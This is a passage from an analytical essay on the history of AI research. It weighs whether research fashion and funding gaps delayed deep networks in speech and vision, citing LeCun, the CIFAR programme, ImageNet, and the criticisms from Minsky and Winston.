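These stories come from people who turned out to be right. Researchers whose unfashionable ideas failed get less attention, and leading conferences reject most submissions anyway. Showing a bias would require comparing the acceptance rates of neural-network papers and other papers with equally good results. The reason given to LeCun in 2010 is stronger evidence of bias than the rejection itself, because it would have excluded any learned system, however accurate.

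In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme under Hinton that brought together researchers including Bengio and LeCun and paid for regular meetings and some research. Its funding was tiny compared with CALO's, but the group produced much of the work that revived deep networks. This suggests that a small amount of long-term funding can matter a great deal when it reaches the right people, though sponsors can't easily identify them in advance.

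Most researchers had sensible reasons not to work on neural networks. A support vector machine had a single best solution that training could reliably find, while a neural network's result depended on its starting weights and a lot of tinkering. Support vector machines and other kernel methods also suited the small image collections of the time, and desktop computers were too slow to train large networks. In speech recognition, the shallow networks that were easy to train did no better than the older statistical models. A young researcher who needed publishable results within three years would have taken a large risk by working on deep networks.

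This defence is strong for 2000 but much weaker for 2010. By then researchers could buy suitable graphics cards, ImageNet existed, and plain deep networks had matched or beaten the best results on handwritten digits. A reviewer who rejected a record-setting program because it learned too much was no longer objecting to poor performance.

### Minsky and Winston

Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, had a different complaint about fashion. In 2003 he said that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He thought researchers had given up on common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets a child understand a story, and were wasting students' time on simple robots.

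He and Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, returned to the subject in May 2011 at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary. Winston partly blamed falling funding after the Cold War and early attempts to commercialise AI. But he mainly criticised what he called "mechanistic balkanization", the division of the field into specialties, each devoted to one technique, such as neural networks or genetic algorithms. He argued that when a conference is about a technique, people choose problems that the technique can handle and neglect the fundamental ones.

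The reception of LeCun's papers partly supports this, since a community with its own preferred tools dismissed an outsider's. But that does not justify Winston's remedy. He named neural networks as an example of narrowness, and within eighteen months that specialty had produced the largest advance in computer vision for years. CALO was the sort of broad project that critics of specialisation wanted, but it did not lead to common sense. Minsky's criticism is harder to test because speech error rates and chess ratings don't measure common sense. The field could have improved on every such benchmark and still neglected it.

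### How much could these factors explain?

Lack of money explains little about progress in speech recognition. The cluster that trained a neural network in 2000 cost about a third of one percent of DARPA's speech and text budget for 2004. DARPA's EARS program also set money aside for methods that departed radically from existing algorithms, according to *Speech Technology*'s *What's New in Government-Sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. DARPA could easily have afforded the machines to try deep networks on telephone calls, but it lacked a reliable way to train them and a reason to expect them to outperform existing methods.

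Money had a clearer effect on computer vision, where progress depended on labelled pictures. Fei-Fei Li has said that she applied for federal grants for the ImageNet project and did not get them. The project went ahead anyway, so the refusals may have delayed it by months rather than a decade.

Research fashion may have delayed image recognition by about two years, from 2010 to 2012. It may have delayed speech recognition for longer, though researchers spent part of the five years between pretraining and the big results waiting for graphics cards they could program easily. If neural networks had been popular in 2000, someone might also have found pretraining or ReLUs several years sooner. Nobody can reliably estimate how much sooner, because that depends on how hard the ideas were to find.

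None of this helps explain chess or SAT solving, where algorithms kept improving without a large sponsor. Fashion also can't explain much of the slow progress in parsing, because parsers had only small collections of annotated sentences to learn from. Fashion probably affected only a few fields for a few years, but those fields included speech and vision, which drew most of the complaints.
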